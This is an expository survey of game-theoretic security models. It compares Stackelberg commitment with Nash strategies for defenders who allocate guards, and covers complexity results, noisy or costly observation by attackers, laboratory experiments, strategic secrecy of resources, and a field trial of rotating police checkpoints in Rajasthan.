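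With one attack and one target per schedule, the search always succeeded, as the theorem implies. With one attack and schedules of two or three targets, the share of games in which the Stackelberg strategy was not a Nash strategy was generally below 6 per cent, and it fell to zero as the number of schedules grew. With two or three attacks, the strategies differed much more often, across a wide range of the other settings.

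The four-target game suggests why extra schedules help. If the guard could also cover targets 2 and 3 together, the defender could use that schedule one third of the time and cover targets 1 and 2 the rest of the time. Target 2 would then be covered all the time and target 1 two thirds of the time, which is the policy she would choose under the SSAS property. She doesn't need every subset of a schedule to be available if another schedule lets her cover target 2 without target 1.

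Korzhyk and colleagues find the results encouraging for the air marshals, whose schedules mostly contain two flights and are numerous relative to the number of targets. The evidence is weaker than it would be with real payoffs, because random draws do not reproduce the similarities among flights or the relationship between the two sides' valuations. Counting games also doesn't measure the loss in the exceptional ones, which was 11.5 in the four-target game. But the test may have overstated the disagreement, because it examined only one Stackelberg strategy per game, and where there were several, another might have been a Nash strategy.

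### Computing a policy against several attacks

When the two strategies differ, the defender must also consider whether she can compute them. In a game written out as a payoff table, the best commitment is easy to find, but a Nash equilibrium is hard to find. Korzhyk shows that the opposite is true when the attacker makes several attacks, each on a single target.

Korzhyk's algorithm for Nash equilibrium begins with a defender who has no guards and an attacker who strikes the most valuable targets. It then increases the defender's resources gradually, in fractions of a guard, and adjusts both strategies to keep them in equilibrium. The number of steps grows only with the square of the number of targets. He also proves that the equilibria are still interchangeable, so a defender who moves unobserved cannot pick the wrong one.

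Finding a Stackelberg strategy is NP-hard even with one guard. Korzhyk proves this using the knapsack problem, the problem of choosing the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. Each item becomes a target. If the item has weight w and value v, the attacker gets w for striking the target when it is unguarded and w − 1 when it is guarded, and the defender loses v if the attacker strikes it. There are also an equal number of dummy targets that are worth nothing to either player, and the attacker has as many attacks as there are items.

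If the defender covers the target for an item of weight w and value v with probability w, the attacker expects zero there and is willing to strike a dummy instead, so the defender avoids a loss of v. With one guard, her coverage probabilities can add up to at most 1, so she must choose the most valuable set of targets whose weights fit within that limit. A fast method for finding her best commitment would therefore solve every knapsack problem. The problem is only weakly NP-hard. The proof depends on payoffs with very many digits, so a practical method may still exist for payoffs on a coarse scale.

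Clanin and Bhattacharya (2022), in *Additive Security Games*, sort the Nash equilibria of these games into seven types, according to which targets each player never, sometimes or always chooses, and give formulas for the players' strategies and payoffs in each type. They also consider a defender who can alter the attacker's payoffs, for instance by making some targets look more important than they are. Finding the best alterations is weakly NP-hard if she commits and faces several attacks. For Nash equilibrium, they give a method that, under some further assumptions, is practical when the numbers are not too large.

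All of this work assumes that the payoffs from separate attacks add up. They may not if, for example, losing two power stations causes a blackout that losing either alone would not. *Security Game with Non-additive Utilities and Multiple Attacker Resources* (2017) drops this assumption. The Nash and Stackelberg strategies still coincide if the game is zero-sum, by the minimax theorem. For other payoffs, the paper analyses the two separately and offers no general equivalence.

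### More than two players

With three or more players, it is not obvious how to define commitment. One player could commit and leave the rest to reach a Nash equilibrium, but there may be several equilibria. All the players could instead commit in turn, but someone would have to decide the order. Korzhyk proposes a single leader who draws everyone's actions from one joint distribution and privately recommends an action to each follower. This adds nothing to ordinary commitment when there is one follower, but it is a different model when there are several. It can be solved quickly for games written out as payoff tables.

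Xu and colleagues use a fixed order of moves in their three-player games. Each player picks a number from an interval, such as the power of a radio signal, after seeing the choices of the players before her. A leader who changes her number affects her payoff both directly and through the others' replies, while a player in a Nash equilibrium considers only the direct effect. The two solutions can therefore coincide only if accounting for the others' replies does not change a leader's best choice. Xu and colleagues also derive a weaker condition under which at least one Stackelberg equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, which is enough if the leader can choose among the Stackelberg equilibria.

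When several defenders each protect their own sites, there may be no stable set of commitments to compare with the Nash strategies. *Equilibrium Analysis of Multi Defender Security Games* models defenders who each commit to a probability distribution over levels of protection for their own targets. A single attacker then strikes the target with the lowest probability of protection, choosing at random if there is a tie. A defender whose target is tied for the lowest probability can shift the attack to someone else by protecting her own targets slightly better, and the others have the same incentive. This competition tends to produce too much spending on security, and the defenders may have no equilibrium even if they randomize.

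### Attackers of unknown type

ARMOR allowed for several types of attacker with different payoffs, but Korzhyk and colleagues left such games out of their analysis. The equivalence does not extend to these games, even if the attacker strikes only once and each guard covers one target. The game in which the attacker always strikes the same target can be adapted to show this. The defender's payoffs stay the same, but the attacker is now equally likely to be one of two types. The first type cares only about target 1. The second has the same payoffs as before at targets 2 and 3 and no interest in target 1.

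Half of all attacks then fall on target 1, so a guard there raises the defender's expected payoff by 1/2 × 2 = 1, compared with at most 1/2 at either of the other targets. In the Nash model, she guards target 1 all the time, the second type attacks target 2, and her expected payoff is −5. As leader, she splits the guard's time evenly between targets 1 and 2. The second type then attacks target 3 instead, and her expected payoff is −1.

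The second type has the same effect here as the second attack did before. The defender must use one policy against both types, and when she takes the attacks as given, the type she cannot divert determines where the guard is most useful.

The two models also seem to differ in computational difficulty, as they do against several attacks. Conitzer and his colleagues have proved that finding the best commitment is NP-hard. In *Open problem*, Conitzer (2026) asks, as he first did in 2015, whether there is a fast way to find a Bayes-Nash equilibrium of such a game. In this equilibrium, each type of attacker responds optimally to the defender, and she responds optimally to the mixture of types. He and his colleagues have a complicated algorithm for finding one, and it appears to be fast, but they have not been able to prove that it always is.

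Conitzer adds that the equilibria appear to be interchangeable in generic games and credits this to a 2026 manuscript by the AI model ChatGPT-6 Astra.

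## What happens when the attacker sees the policy badly or not at all

The calculations so far assume that the attacker either knows the defender's probabilities exactly or can't observe them at all. Real attackers are usually somewhere in between. They may watch a checkpoint for only a few days, misread what they see, decide that watching isn't worthwhile, or notice uniformed officers but miss those in plain clothes. Economists have studied such cases mostly for leaders who commit to a single action, and the first result suggested that commitment has no value unless the follower observes it perfectly.

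### A slightly unreliable signal

In Conitzer's game, the leader gets 2 if she commits to Down and the follower replies with Right, but only 1 if she cannot commit. Suppose the follower sees only a signal of her action, "up" or "down", which is correct 99 per cent of the time.

If he is sure that she plays Down, he will treat an "up" signal as a rare error and still play Right. But if he plays Right after either signal, she would rather play Up, which earns her 3, so he cannot be sure that she plays Down. The only equilibrium in pure strategies is the one without commitment, in which she plays Up, he plays Left after either signal, and each gets 1. The same argument holds even if the signal is wrong only once in a million times. Bagwell (1995) concluded in *Commitment and observability in games* that even slight noise eliminates the first mover's advantage.

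Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on ignoring mixed strategies. The game also has an equilibrium in which the leader plays Down with probability 0.99. When the follower then receives the signal "up", it is equally likely that she played Up and the signal is right (0.01 × 0.99) or that she played Down and the signal is wrong (0.99 × 0.01), so he is indifferent and plays Right with probability 0.49. After the signal "down", he always plays Right. The leader's expected payoff is 1.99 from either action, almost as much as with perfect observation. If the signal is wrong 10 per cent of the time, a similar equilibrium gives her 1.875.

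There is a third equilibrium, in which she hardly ever plays Down and gets about 1. Van Damme and Hurkens therefore needed a reason to expect the favourable equilibrium, and showed that a theory of equilibrium selection built from earlier proposals selects it. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger extended the analysis to more players in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* (1996). They found that, except in games with special ties, at least one equilibrium outcome of the game with perfect observation approximately survives when the noise is small.

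Giovanni Maggi showed that the leader can keep her advantage even in pure strategies if she has private information, as Korzhyk and colleagues note. For example, consider a variant of Conitzer's game with a one in ten chance that Down is so bad for the leader that she always plays Up. Only she knows whether this is the case. Otherwise, she has the usual payoffs and plays Down. The signal "up" is now eleven times as likely to be correct as to be an error, so the follower plays Left when he receives it. A leader with the usual payoffs gets 1.98 from Down and only 1.02 from Up, so she has no reason to deviate.

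In this variant, the follower pays attention to the signal because he does not already know what the leader will do. Attackers are often in that position. For example, the formulas behind ARMOR's payoffs are confidential, so an outsider could not work out the airport's policy and then dismiss what he saw at the checkpoints as chance.

### Paying to look

The same difficulty arises when the follower can observe the leader perfectly, but only at a cost. If he is certain she will play Down, he will not pay even 0.01 to confirm it, and if he does not look, she will play Up.

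Mixing solves the problem in Conitzer's game. If the leader plays Down with probability 0.99, looking lowers the follower's payoff by 0.01, but one time in a hundred it saves him from a wrong reply that would lower his payoff by 1. He is therefore indifferent between looking and playing Right without looking. If he looks half the time, Up gives the leader 1 or 3 with equal probability. That averages 2, the same as she gets from Down, so she keeps the full value of committing to Down.

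*The Fragility of Commitment* examines standard models of competition between firms in which a leader sets a quantity or price and a follower can pay a small cost to observe it. The equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the follower could not observe the leader's choice at all. Commitment regains its value if the players are not fully rational, for instance if they sometimes make mistakes but choose better actions more often than worse ones, because the follower then has a reason to check what the leader did.

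The value of commitment also depends on what the follower can observe. In *The Value of Commitment in Contests and Tournaments when Observation is Costly*, Morgan and Várdy (2005) compared two kinds of competition for a prize. In their contests, the follower can pay to see how much effort the leader made but not how effective it was, and commitment loses all its value, however small the cost. In their tournaments, he can pay to see the effectiveness but not the effort, and commitment keeps its full value if the cost is low enough. The difference makes sense if he can predict her effort but not her luck. In *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) instead lets the follower buy a signal of the leader's action and choose its precision, and finds a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment even in a contest.

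### One day of surveillance

Bagwell's result requires the follower to have a single best response to each of the leader's choices. In security games, the defender's best commitment usually leaves the attacker indifferent between several targets, so he can choose among them based on what he has seen without lowering his payoff.

Take the running example with one attack, and suppose that the defender has fixed her policy without publishing it. The attacker sees where the guard is on one day and strikes on another. If the guard was at target 1, he strikes target 2 or 3 with equal probability. If the guard was elsewhere, he strikes target 1 with probability 9/52, or about 0.17, and otherwise chooses evenly between targets 2 and 3. Let t be the probability that she covers target 1. Her expected payoff is

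(9/52) × (−9.5 + 12t − 2.5t²) − 1.5 − 1.5t,

which is highest at t = 2/3. She therefore keeps to coverage of (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), under which every target gives him 5/3 and his replies are all best responses. If she covered target 1 less often, he would be more likely to see the guard elsewhere and attack it.

The defender's expected payoff in this equilibrium is about −2.95. She would get −2.5 if the attacker knew her policy exactly and −7.2 if he saw nothing, so a single day of surveillance can give her most of the value of commitment. But there is another equilibrium, in which he ignores what he sees and plays his usual Nash strategy, and she gets −7.2. The calculation assumes that she uses the same probabilities on both days. If she could put the guard at target 1 on the day he watches and then change the policy, he would learn nothing useful from watching.

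### Laboratory tests

Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested Bagwell's prediction on students at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their game is Conitzer's with the payoffs converted into Deutschmarks. Each of the leader's payoffs is her payoff in Conitzer's game plus 1, then multiplied by 1.60. A wrong reply costs the follower 1.60 Deutschmarks, whichever action the leader has chosen.

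Forty students took part in each of three versions, half as leaders and half as followers. In one version, the follower saw the leader's choice. In the other two, the follower received a signal of that choice, which was correct with probability 0.99 or 0.9. The leader drew from an urn of 100 numbered chips to determine whether the signal would be correct. Everyone kept the same role for five rounds, and in each round they met a new opponent and then learned the true outcome. Huck and Müller later ran the noisiest version for ten rounds with another 22 students.

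| Probability of a correct signal | Rounds | Leaders who chose the equivalent of Down, first round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 0.99 | 5 | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

With 10 per cent noise, most leaders first played as Bagwell's argument predicts but changed their play with experience. In Bagwell's equilibrium, followers ignore the signal and always play the equivalent of Left. In the noisy versions, followers who received the signal for Down played the equivalent of Left in only 16 of 212 cases. They trusted the signal, and the leaders learned that committing was to their advantage. The published article, *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), also found no support for Bagwell's result among experienced players.

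It is harder to tell whether the students were playing van Damme and Hurkens's mixed equilibrium. The leaders' choices in the last round are consistent with it. The real test would be how followers responded to the signal for Up, but hardly any received that signal once most leaders had settled on Down. A simpler explanation is that two of the eleven leaders in the ten-round session chose Up in almost every round because they thought it less risky. With two such leaders among eleven and 10 per cent noise, the signal for Up is correct two times in three, so a follower does best to believe it. As in the example of private information, the signal was useful because the leaders differed.

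The results cannot be applied directly to a defender who randomizes, because the leaders committed to one of two actions, not to a set of probabilities, and the students had only one action to detect. Huck and Müller expected that with more actions, play might settle between the outcomes with and without commitment. The version without noise also shows a problem with repeating a simple game, since some leaders gave up a profitable action for no obvious reason, and Huck and Müller suspected boredom. Morgan and Várdy (2004), in *An experimental study of commitment in Stackelberg games with observation costs*, also studied costly observation in the laboratory.

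Experiments on security games are closer to the defender's problem. Pita, Jain and others gave human attackers a limited number of observations of a randomized defence and tested several defender strategies against them. Korzhyk and colleagues report that the best results came from a strategy that allowed for anchoring bias, a tendency to stay too close to an initial guess about the probabilities. Suppose the attacker in the running example gives weight 0.2 to the assumption that coverage is equal everywhere. He will then see coverage of (2/3, 1/6, 1/6) as (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and attack target 1, and the defender will lose 10.33. If she instead covers target 1 with probability 0.76 and the others with 0.12 each, he attacks target 2 or 3, and she gets −2.64.

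### An attacker who may or may not be watching

The defender may also be unsure whether the attacker knows her policy at all. Korzhyk and colleagues propose a model in which the attacker has probability p of observing the policy exactly and otherwise sees nothing. The defender chooses her policy without knowing which is the case. The model is the Stackelberg model when p = 1 and the Nash model when p = 0.

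If a policy is both a Stackelberg strategy and a Nash strategy, it is an equilibrium strategy in this model for every value of *p*. To see why, call the policy *c* and let *a* be an attack strategy that forms a Nash equilibrium with it. An attacker who observes the defender's policy plays his best response to it, and one who doesn't observe it plays *a*. The defender cannot gain against the first attacker by switching from *c* to another policy, because *c* is the best policy to commit to. She cannot gain against the second either, because *c* is a best response to *a*. Her overall payoff is an average of the two cases weighted by *p*, so switching cannot raise it for any value of *p*.

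By the equivalence theorem, this applies to every security game with a single attack and the SSAS property. In the running example, the defender uses (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Her expected payoff is −2.5 if the attacker observes her policy and −7.2 if he doesn't, which averages to −7.2 + 4.7p, where p is the probability that he observes it. She can choose her policy without estimating p, but her expected gain from committing depends on it.

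### How likely must observation be?

When the two strategies differ, the value of p matters. With two attacks in the running example, the Nash policy earns the defender −12.5 whether or not the attacker observes it. The Stackelberg policy earns her −5 against an observer and −12.83 against an attacker who sees nothing and follows his Nash plan, which is to strike target 1 for certain and choose evenly between targets 2 and 3 for the second attack. The Stackelberg policy is better if

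−5p − 12.83(1 − p) > −12.5,

that is, if p is above 2/47, or about 4 per cent. She risks losing a third of a unit for the chance to gain 7.5. If she adds a margin for error and covers the targets with probabilities 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, the threshold rises only to about 4.5 per cent.

This comparison holds the unobserving attacker's plan fixed, although in general he might change it if he expected the defender to use a different policy. His plan is still a best response here, because he gets 5/3 from every target under the Stackelberg policy. Above the threshold, the Stackelberg policy and this plan are part of an equilibrium of Korzhyk and colleagues' model, even though the policy is not a Nash strategy of the original game.

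In the four-target game with fixed pairs, the Stackelberg policy lowers the defender's payoff by 0.5 if the attacker is not watching and raises it by 11.5 if he is, so the threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 11.5), again about 4 per cent. The threshold is low in both games because a guard does little to reduce the damage from an attack, while a change of target makes a large difference. In Conitzer's game the corresponding loss and gain are 0.5 and 1.5, so the Stackelberg strategy beats the Nash strategy only if the chance of observation is above 25 per cent.

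### A solution that is neither Nash nor Stackelberg

Choosing between the two standard strategies is not always enough. Korzhyk gives an example in which the leader can play Up or Down and the follower has four replies:

| | Far left | Left | Right | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 9, 10 | 0, 9 | 1, 8 | 10, 0 |
| Down | 10, 0 | 1, 8 | 0, 9 | 9, 10 |

In the only Nash equilibrium, the leader plays each action half the time, the follower chooses evenly between Left and Right, and the leader gets 0.5. If the leader can commit, she plays Up with probability 8/9. The follower then plays Far left, which gives the leader about 9.11. By symmetry, she gets the same payoff if she plays Down with probability 8/9 and the follower plays Far right.

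Suppose the follower observes the leader's probabilities 99 per cent of the time. It is then not an equilibrium for the leader always to use the same one of the two Stackelberg strategies. If the follower expected the one that favours Up, a follower who saw nothing would play Far left, and the leader could profit by secretly switching to the one that favours Down. A follower who observed the switch would reply with Far right and still give her 9.11, while one who did not would stay with Far left, against which Down is the better action.

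In the only equilibrium, the leader tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two Stackelberg strategies to commit to. A follower who observes the commitment learns which strategy the coin selected and its probabilities, but not the leader's final action. A follower who sees nothing chooses Left or Right with equal probability. The leader's expected payoff is about 9.03. Committing to a single fifty-fifty mixture of Up and Down instead would not work, because a follower who observed it would have no reason to play Far left or Far right.

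Korzhyk proves that the leader never needs to randomize over more policies than she has actions. He also gives an algorithm that starts with a few policies, solves the game restricted to them and adds the leader's best response, repeating the last two steps until no policy would improve her payoff. In tests on games with 15 actions per player, the solution very often matched a Nash strategy and quite often a Stackelberg strategy. It frequently matched both in games drawn from standard economic and strategic models, but it was more sensitive to p in games with uniformly random payoffs.

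The main practical difficulty is estimating p. Korzhyk leaves open how the leader should act if she can influence p, for instance by concealing part of her defence.

### When only part of the policy is visible

An attacker may see some of the defender's actions clearly and others not at all. Conitzer calls the defender's position in such cases partial commitment. The defender can commit to the probabilities the attacker sees, but the attacker knows she will choose the rest in her own interest.

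In the running example with a single attack, partial commitment is as good for the defender as full commitment. If the attacker can see only how often the guard is at target 2, the defender covers it with probability just under 1/6, and he attacks it. Since he doesn't attack targets 1 and 3, she has no reason to shift the guard between them, and he can trust her to keep both covered well enough. She gets about −2.5, and she gets the same if he can see only how often she covers target 1.

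When the attacker can strike two targets, the outcome depends on which target's coverage he can see. If he can see the coverage of target 1, the defender sets it slightly above 2/3 and divides the remaining time evenly between the other two. He attacks those two, so she has no reason to favour either, and she gets about −5, as with full commitment.

If the attacker can see only the coverage of target 2, the defender again does best to set it just under 1/6. He then attacks target 2 for certain. She would like him to make his second attack on target 3, but if he did, she would want to move her hidden coverage from target 1 to target 3, where it would do more good. He foresees this, and in equilibrium he makes his second attack on target 1 with probability 3/4 and on target 3 with probability 1/4. Her coverage is still almost exactly (2/3, 1/6, 1/6), but she gets only about −10.9, which is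 better than the −12.5 she would get with no commitment but far short of −5.

A leader with limited commitment can do worse than one with no commitment at all. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, study a leader who can commit only to keeping her action within one of several given sets. If the sets are intervals that do not overlap, her payoff lies between what she would get with full commitment and what she would get if both players moved at once. With other collections of sets, her payoff may fall below the lowest she could get from simultaneous moves.

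## When hiding resources beats announcing a policy

The theorem that committing to a mixed strategy never hurts the defender assumes that the attacker knows everything about the game except which strategy she will choose. Real defenders usually have other private information, such as how many officers are on duty. If each officer guards one target and the defender publishes her true coverage probabilities, the attacker can add them up to get the number of officers. She may lose more by revealing this than she gains by committing.

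### The disguised-resource game

Police forces often put plainclothes officers on the street alongside uniformed ones, although the Stackelberg model suggests that they should announce their whole policy. To explain this, Guo, An and colleagues proposed a game in which the defender can conceal some of her resources (*Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games*, 2017).

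1. Chance determines how many units the defender has. Both players know the probability p(θ) of each number θ, but only she learns the actual number.
2. She decides how many units to show. She can show any number s up to θ, and she may choose it at random. She cannot show units that she doesn't have.
3. She assigns all her units to targets, including the hidden ones.
4. The attacker sees s, but neither the assignment nor the coverage probabilities, and picks a target.

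The attacker uses s to revise his estimate of the defender's strength. If a defender with θ units shows s of them with probability π(s|θ), Bayes' rule gives him

probability of θ after seeing s = p(θ) × π(s|θ) / Σ p(θ′) × π(s|θ′),

where the sum runs over every θ′ that is at least s. The rule says nothing about a number that no defender would show in equilibrium. Guo and colleagues assume that an attacker who sees such a number concludes that she is hiding nothing.

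Guo and colleagues solve the game for a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In this equilibrium, the defender shows and covers what is best for her at every level of strength, given how the attacker responds to each number she shows. The attacker responds in the way that is best for him, given his revised estimate of her strength. As in the Nash model, he has to work out for himself how often she hides units. Guo and colleagues compare her payoff with what she would get in a strong Stackelberg equilibrium if she revealed her number of units and committed to a coverage policy.

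### An example in which hiding wins

A police station has three districts to protect, A, B and C. It has one patrol unit on half of all days and two on the other half. An attack on an unguarded district gives the attacker 12 in A or B and 2 in C, and the police lose the same amount. If a unit guards the district, both sides get zero.

| | Police show all units and commit | Police hide the second unit |
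|---|---|---|
| Coverage of A, B and C with one unit | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| Police payoff with one unit | −6 | −6 |
| Coverage of A, B and C with two units | 7/8, 7/8, 1/4 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Police payoff with two units | −1.5 | 0 |
| Average police payoff | −3.75 | −3 |

If the attacker knows there are two units, the police cannot guard only A and B, because he would attack C. They have to spend a quarter of one unit's time in C, which leaves small gaps in the other two districts.

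If the police always show just one unit, the attacker cannot tell the two kinds of day apart. Across both kinds of day, A and B are each covered three quarters of the time on average, so he expects 3 from attacking either of them and 2 from attacking C. He therefore attacks A or B, and on two-unit days he always runs into a patrol. The police have no reason to show the second unit, since that would lower their payoff on those days from 0 to −1.5.

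This equilibrium requires that two-unit days make up no more than 2/3 of all days. If q is their share, the attacker expects 6(1 − q) from A or B, which is at least 2 only when q ≤ 2/3. Above that, he mostly attacks C. The police then get −1.5 on two-unit days, as they would with open commitment, but their payoff on one-unit days rises from −6 to −3, because the attacker overestimates their strength and stays away from A and B even when those targets are poorly defended.

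Hiding a unit can help even if the police have enough units to guard every target. *Strategic Information Revelation and Commitment in Security Games*, a workshop version of the same research by Guo, An and colleagues, gives an example with two districts and one or two units. A capture is worth 4 to the police in the first district and 2 in the second. If the police have two units and show both, the attacker chooses the district where he loses less if captured, and the police get 2. If they hide one unit, he attacks the first district 40 per cent of the time, and they get 2.8 on average.

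### An example in which commitment wins

Suppose that catching the attacker in district C of the first example is worth 8 to the police instead of 0, while his payoffs stay the same. If the police hide the second unit, he never attacks C, so they still get −6 with one unit and 0 with two.

If they show both units and commit to coverage of 7/8, 7/8 and 1/4, the attacker is indifferent among the three districts and, under the usual convention, attacks C. Their expected payoff is 1/4 × 8 − 3/4 × 2 = 0.5. They therefore do better with commitment than with secrecy on two-unit days, which raises their overall average from −3 to −2.75.

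Guo and colleagues prove that in a zero-sum disguised-resource game, the defender does at least as well in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium as with open commitment, however many units she has. Because the game is zero-sum, the coverage she would have committed to with her actual number of units guarantees her the Stackelberg payoff against any attack, including the one the attacker chooses after seeing s. Her best response to that attack must give her at least as much. She may get more, because the attacker doesn't know how many units she has and may choose an attack that isn't his best against her actual number.

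The other main theorem describes games in which hiding may add nothing. Suppose the possible numbers of units are close enough together that an attacker who knew the number would choose among the same targets in every case. Then there is an equilibrium in which he uses the same mixed strategy whatever he sees, and the defender gets only her Nash payoff. Open commitment gives her at least that much. The three-district example doesn't meet the condition, because the attacker chooses between A and B if there is one unit but among all three districts if there are two.

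The running example satisfies the condition if the defender is equally likely to have one guard or two. In this equilibrium, the attacker plays his usual Nash strategy in either case, so hiding the second guard has no effect. The defender gets −7.2 with one guard and −6.6 with two, compared with −2.5 and −1.5 if she reveals the number and commits.

### Publishing a policy while hiding the numbers

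These comparisons treat secrecy and commitment as alternatives, but a defender may be able to combine them. She could commit to a plan covering every possible number of units before she learns how many she will have, publish the plan, and conceal only the number available that day. The theorem that commitment never hurts still applies, because the plan is a single strategy in a larger game.

In the original three-district example, the police could publish both coverage policies in the right-hand column of the table and announce that they will show one unit every day. The attacker still wouldn't know which kind of day it was. He would attack A or B, and the police would average −3, as they do with secrecy. By the minimax theorem, the best published plan and the secret equilibrium give the same average payoff in every zero-sum game of this kind. The police do worse when the attacker can learn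 from the published policy how many units they have that day.

Such a plan is harder to make credible than a fixed coverage policy. For example, with the reward of 8 in district C, the police would want to show both units on two-unit days if they could then commit. An attacker would need a reason to believe that the police would still hide one.

### How close to zero-sum a game must be

To see how often secrecy wins, Guo and colleagues generated random games with 20 targets and between one and eight units. They set each of the defender's payoffs to

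ω × (the zero-sum payoff) + (1 − ω) × (a random payoff),

so the game is zero-sum at ω = 1, and the two sides' payoffs are unrelated at ω = 0. They tested values of ω from 0.8 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 games.

Secrecy gave the defender a higher average payoff than open commitment when ω was above about 0.93, and a lower one below that. Secrecy also beat the ordinary Nash equilibrium at every value tested. Secrecy helped least when the defender was of about average strength, because the attacker prepares for an average defender and makes his largest mistakes against very weak or very strong ones.

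Guo and colleagues argue that most security problems are close to zero-sum, which would help explain why police forces use both methods. But a small departure from zero-sum reversed the ranking of the two methods, and they acknowledge that a zero-sum model is at best an approximation, since the two sides may not care about each other's costs. The threshold of 0.93 also depends on how they sampled the payoffs. Their algorithm searches for any equilibrium that meets its conditions, not the best or worst one for the defender, so another equilibrium of the same game might give a different comparison.

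### Secrecy, deception and displays of strength

A defender may want to hide more than the number of guards. *Reasons for Secrecy and Deception in Homeland‐Security Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2010) reviews game-theoretic explanations of why she might prefer secrecy or deception to disclosure. *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation* (Zhuang and Bier, 2011) lets the first mover disclose her allocation truthfully, give false information about it or reveal nothing. Her choice depends on both sides' costs and private information.

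*Modeling secrecy and deception in a multiple-period attacker–defender signaling game* (Zhuang, Bier and Alagoz, 2010) extended this approach to repeated encounters. When the defender has private information about how well her defences work, what she values or what protection costs her, secrecy and deception can give her more security for the same money, sometimes for more than one period.

The disguised-resource game doesn't allow this kind of deception. Displaying a patrol unit proves that it exists, so the defender can appear weaker than she is, by hiding units, but not stronger. Merely claiming to have two units proves nothing, because if the claim deterred attackers, a station with one unit would make it every day and attackers would learn to ignore it.

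A strong defender may prefer to show its strength. Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2021), in *Strategically revealing intentions in General Lotto games*, studied this in a game where two players divide their resources over several battlefields, and whoever sends more to a battlefield wins its value. Each player may randomize, as long as the total they send stays within their budget on average. If both players value the battlefields equally and choose simultaneously, the player with the smaller budget X wins a share X/(2Y) of the total value in equilibrium, where Y is the larger budget.

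Paarporn and colleagues then let player B publicly place resources on some battlefields before the main contest, and B cannot move them later. For each of these battlefields, player A must either match B's resources and take it or withdraw and leave it to B. The players then use their remaining resources to compete for the other battlefields.

Suppose that B has a budget of 1.5 and A has 1. Without an announcement, B wins 2/3 of the total value. If B places slightly more than 1 on a battlefield worth a share v, A cannot match it and has to withdraw. B has about 0.5 left against A's 1 and wins a quarter of the remaining value, for a total of

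v + (1 − v)/4 = 1/4 + 3v/4.

This is more than 2/3 if v is greater than 5/9. With v = 0.8, for example, B's share rises from 0.67 to 0.85.

When both players value the battlefields equally, the general result is as follows:

| B's budget compared with A's | When B can gain by announcing |
|---|---|
| Smaller | Never |
| Between one and two times as large, with ratio r | If the battlefield's share of the total value is above 1 − 1/[r(3 − r)] |
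| At least twice as large, with ratio r | If the battlefield's share of the total value is above 1/r |

These conditions apply to an announcement on a single battlefield. Such an announcement helps only if B places more on that battlefield than A's entire budget. The earlier paper *When showing your hand pays off* (Chandan, Paarporn and Marden, 2020) also found that the weaker of two players never gains by announcing. With three players, however, when two face a common adversary on separate fronts, one of the two sometimes gains by announcing.

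B's gain does not contradict the minimax theorem, even though the payoffs always add up to the same total, because the announcement also changes the rules. In the ordinary game, A only has to stay within budget on average, so A could send slightly more than 1 to the announced battlefield with a probability just below one. After an announcement, A must match B's resources out of the actual budget or withdraw. The result therefore applies to displays of force that an opponent cannot match, and has little bearing on publishing probabilities.

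The weaker player, B, can gain by announcing resources if the two sides value the battlefields differently. Paarporn and colleagues consider two battlefields, where each player values a different one more. B can announce resources on the one it values more, and A may give it up because A cares more about the other. In their numerical example, this improves on B's best equilibrium payoff by only about 1 per cent but can improve on the second-best by up to 20 per cent, so the announcement mainly protects B from a poor equilibrium.

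### Announced and unannounced enforcement

Economists have asked a similar question about ordinary law enforcement. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) used the policing of speeding drivers to ask whether schools should tell pupils what an exam will cover. He concluded that the answer depends on how hard learning is and how much monitoring costs, and that pupils who find learning hard should know exactly what the exam requires.

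Suppose there are 100 stretches of road, speeding on any one of them is worth 20 to a driver, and the fine is 100. If the police place ten patrols at secret random locations, the expected fine is 10 per stretch, so everyone speeds on every stretch. If they announce the locations, drivers slow down on those ten stretches. With 25 patrols, secrecy is better because the expected fine rises to 25 and nobody speeds, whereas announcing the locations would slow drivers on only 25 stretches.

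An announcement of this sort reveals the outcome of the random draw, not just the probabilities. With ten patrols, the police could do better than either policy by naming 49 stretches and patrolling ten of them, chosen at random each day. The expected fine on each stretch would be about 20.4, enough to stop speeding on all 49. Drivers would know the probabilities but not the patrols' locations, as in the Stackelberg model.

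The comparison with a security game is limited, because a driver can speed on every stretch while the attacker strikes only one target. The police gain from each stretch where drivers don't speed, even if they speed on all the others. A defender who reveals today's guarded targets usually just sends the attacker to another target.

The best field evidence on predictable enforcement comes from *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024), a randomized trial of drunk-driving checkpoints run with the state police in Rajasthan, India, in 2010 and 2011. The pilot covered 40 police stations and the main phase 183, in an area with about 30 million people. Police almost never ran such checks before the trial, and surveyors who spent 925 nights at control stations saw a checkpoint on only seven of those nights.

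The police chief first ranked the three best places to catch drunk drivers in each station's area. Banerjee and colleagues then randomly assigned each station to one of three groups. Stations in the fixed group held their checkpoints at the best place, on the best day of the week, as far as they could. Stations in the rotating group moved their checkpoints among the three places on random days, following a schedule the research team had drawn up in advance. The control group ran no campaign. For the first two groups, the team also randomized how many checkpoints each station held per week, from one to three, and how long it continued.

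Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent, according to the study's abstract, while fixed checkpoints had no significant effect. The introduction gives about the same figures for both groups of stations combined and attributes the effect mainly to the rotating ones. The Center for Evidence-Based Crime Policy, in its summary of the study, puts the reduction at 29 to 30 per cent for the rotating stations alone. It also notes signs that daytime accidents rose in those areas, so some accidents may have shifted from night to day.

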